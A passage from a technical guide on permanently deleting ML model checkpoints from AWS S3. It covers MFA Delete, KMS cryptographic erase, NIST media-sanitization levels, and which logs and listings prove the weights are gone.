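Those codes usually change every 30 seconds, so somebody would have to keep typing new ones throughout a 12-minute purge. It is more practical for the root user to turn MFA Delete off, let the purge role do its work and then turn it on again:

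```
aws s3api put-bucket-versioning --bucket BUCKET \
  --versioning-configuration Status=Enabled,MFADelete=Disabled \
  --mfa "DEVICE-SERIAL CODE"
```

While it is off, an attacker with stolen credentials can destroy any version in the bucket, including the five checkpoints the team wants to keep. The bucket's freeze policy limits that risk by denying version deletes to everyone except the purge role.

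AWS's *Configuring MFA delete* also states that customers can't use the feature with lifecycle configurations. A team that turns on versioning and MFA Delete to protect its checkpoints therefore can't have S3 remove the old ones automatically. In the example run, all 355 would stay until the root user acted. Storage Lens can show which buckets have MFA Delete on, which is worth checking before planning a purge around lifecycle rules.

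### Destroying the encryption key

If S3 stores a file in encrypted form, cryptographic erase destroys the key so that every remaining copy of that encrypted data is unreadable. It can make 4,970 TB unreadable in one step, including versions that the engineer failed to list or can't delete because of Object Lock.

Destroying the encryption key works only if the customer controls it. By default, S3 encrypts new files with keys that AWS manages and customers can't destroy. A team can instead use its own key in AWS's Key Management Service (KMS). S3 then encrypts each file with a separate data key and stores that key beside the file, encrypted under the team's KMS key. Without the KMS key, nobody can recover the data keys.

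KMS deletes a key only after a waiting period, which the customer can set from 7 to 30 days and which defaults to 30. During that time, nobody can decrypt anything with the key, but an administrator can cancel the deletion and make the weights readable again. A team that generated the key itself and imported it into KMS can remove it without waiting, but then has to destroy its own copy as well.

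Several other things can go wrong:

- **Other data under the key.** If the whole bucket uses one key, destroying it also destroys the five checkpoints the team wants to keep, and anything else that S3 encrypted with it. A separate key for each run avoids most of this. The team can copy the finished model to another bucket under another key before destroying the run's key.
- **Files from before the change.** Switching a bucket to a new key doesn't re-encrypt the files already in it. If the team switched from AWS's keys to its own at the end of day 10, destroying the team's key leaves the first 120 checkpoints readable.
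- **Replicas.** KMS keys belong to a region, and a replication rule names the key for the destination. The replicas stay readable until the team destroys that key too.
- **Copies that somebody has already read.** S3 decrypts a file for every authorized reader. A checkpoint on a researcher's disk, in the memory of a GPU server or in another bucket under another key is unaffected.

Disabling the key also quickly blocks reads before a purge, but any pending replication will then fail because S3 needs the key to copy a file. Lifecycle rules skip source versions whose replication failed. Deleting by version ID still works because S3 doesn't have to decrypt a file to delete it.

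The current US guidance on destroying data is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from NIST, the government's standards agency. The second revision, released on September 26, 2025, replaced the 2014 edition. It defines sanitization as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so the right method depends on who might try to recover the data. The revision also expanded the advice on cryptographic erase and clarified when keys managed outside the storage device may be acceptable. This is relevant to S3 because KMS holds the key separately from the files.

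The draft that NIST published for comment that July explains the methods in more detail. In it, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) describe three levels:

| Level | Protects against | Closest equivalent for weights in S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Simple recovery through the interface that users have | Deleting every version |
| Purge | Recovery with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques | Destroying the encryption key |
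| Destroy | The same, and nobody can use the device again | None, because the customer has no access to the disks |

The last column is an interpretation, since the draft doesn't discuss S3. The draft does state that cryptographic erase may be the only viable way to purge cloud storage. BitRaser, which sells data-erasure software, reports the same point in its summary of the final guidelines, along with a warning about backed-up keys.

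The draft recommends considering cryptographic erase only when the organization encrypted all the data before storing it and can destroy every copy of the key. It advises against the method if anyone stored sensitive data unencrypted beforehand, or if nobody knows whether that happened. For checkpoints, the safest plan is to schedule the key for deletion and also delete the versions. Deleting the versions takes effect at once, and destroying the key covers any copies the list missed that were encrypted under the same key.

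### What each piece of evidence shows

After the purge, the team may have to convince a manager, a customer or a regulator that the weights are gone. The available evidence varies a lot in strength:

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Deleted" in S3's response | S3 accepted the request | Whether the version was ever in that bucket |
| 404 for the key | The key has no readable current version | Old versions behind a delete marker |
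| 404 for the key with a version ID | That version isn't in that bucket | Other versions and other buckets |
| Version listing with nothing left to delete | No old versions or markers under that prefix | Unfinished uploads, other prefixes and other buckets |
| Inventory from a later date | Nothing had come back when S3 made the report | Unfinished uploads, and buckets without an inventory |
| CloudTrail data events | Who sent the deletes and when | Lifecycle deletions, and anything before logging began |
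| Server access logs | Deletes by scripts and lifecycle rules | Requests that AWS didn't log |
| Record of key deletion | Nobody can use that key again | Copies under other keys or already decrypted |

An ordinary 404 is weak evidence that the weights are gone, because in the example run every deleted checkpoint returned one before the purge began. The version listing is much stronger evidence. For the source bucket, it should show exactly 5,000 files, all current, and no delete markers. The engineer has to read every page of results and check the list of unfinished uploads separately.

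A wrong prefix also produces an empty listing, so the engineer can run the same command before the purge and save the result for comparison. If the command found 355,000 old versions on Monday and none on Tuesday, with the same prefix and credentials, that is evidence that the purge removed them. Similarly, reading A1 by its ID should return the file before the purge and a 404 afterwards.

S3 Inventory adds a check that doesn't depend on the purge script. A report from the following week is more useful than one from the next morning, because reports can miss recent changes. The later report can also show an old checkpoint that a restarted machine has uploaded from its local disk or a colleague has restored from a backup. If the checkpoint is under another prefix, the engineer can still find it by matching file sizes against the sizes in `before.json`.

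If the team no longer needs the bucket, deleting it provides a further check. S3 deletes a bucket only if it holds no versions or delete markers, so a successful deletion shows that none remained. Somebody else may then be able to claim the old name, so the team should first make sure that no program still writes to the bucket.

#### Delete logs

Unlike listings, logs show who destroyed the weights and when, which can matter in an investigation. The team has to turn on CloudTrail data events before the purge. Once they are on, it is worth deleting a few dummy files in bulk to see how much detail the logs capture before purging the weights.

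CloudTrail does not record lifecycle deletions because, according to AWS, it captures requests to S3's external endpoints, while lifecycle rules act through internal ones. If a lifecycle rule purged all 355 checkpoints, the CloudTrail log would not show it, and an auditor could wrongly conclude that nobody had deleted them.

Server access logs record what lifecycle rules do. `S3.EXPIRE.OBJECT` marks a permanent deletion, `S3.CREATE.DELETEMARKER` marks a file that a rule only hid, and `S3.DELETE.UPLOAD` marks the removal of an unfinished upload. An auditor needs to tell these apart because `S3.CREATE.DELETEMARKER` entries show that the weights were still there.

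S3 delivers these logs only on a best-effort basis, so if they show 354,000 expirations for 355,000 versions, the missing thousand could be versions that survived or log entries that never arrived. The team can check the version listing to find out which. S3 can also send a notification for each lifecycle expiration, which gives the team a second record to compare.

#### Documenting the result

Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft distinguishes verification, which checks whether the deletion technique finished successfully, from validation, which decides whether the target data is inaccessible. It gives too narrow a scope as one reason to reject a result. A purge of the example run's source bucket could pass verification and still fail validation because a forgotten replica bucket holds the first 180 checkpoints.

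The draft also recommends a certificate for each sanitized device, with its serial number, the method, the tool and its version, and the name of the person who checked the result. A cloud customer doesn't know the serial numbers, so a useful substitute would list the accounts, buckets and prefixes searched. It would also include the version lists from before and after the deletion, S3's responses, the later inventory and the status of any encryption keys. It should name the places that nobody could check, such as a destination bucket in another company's account.

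These records need some protection because a version ID may still open a replica in a bucket that the team missed, even after the original version is deleted. The team should also keep the records outside the purged bucket.

### What the customer can't observe

All of this evidence comes from AWS's interface. It can show that S3 no longer returns the weights to the customer, but not when the data leaves AWS's disks. S3 Standard stores each file redundantly across several data centers, and customers can't inspect the hardware or see any internal copies.

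For most teams, the remaining risk that someone recovers a deleted shard from the disks is much smaller than the risk from a forgotten replica or backup. That person would need access inside AWS and would have to find and reassemble the data before other customers' files overwrote it. A government or a well-placed insider might be able to do that, but an outsider with a stolen password could not.

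Standards for sanitizing cloud storage are incomplete. NIST's 2025 guidelines leave most technical detail to other documents, including IEEE 2883, an engineering standard for sanitizing storage. The part of the IEEE 2883 series on cloud and virtual storage is still under development, according to a presentation by SNIA, a storage industry association. Customers therefore have to rely on the provider's contract and on independent audits of how the provider handles old disks.

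A team that doesn't want to rely on AWS can encrypt checkpoints before uploading them and keep the key outside AWS. Destroying the key then makes any remnants on AWS's disks unreadable. The team has to protect the key for as long as it needs the weights, because losing it would make the stored weights unreadable too. It also has to encrypt the files before the first upload, since encrypting them later doesn't protect copies that AWS already holds.
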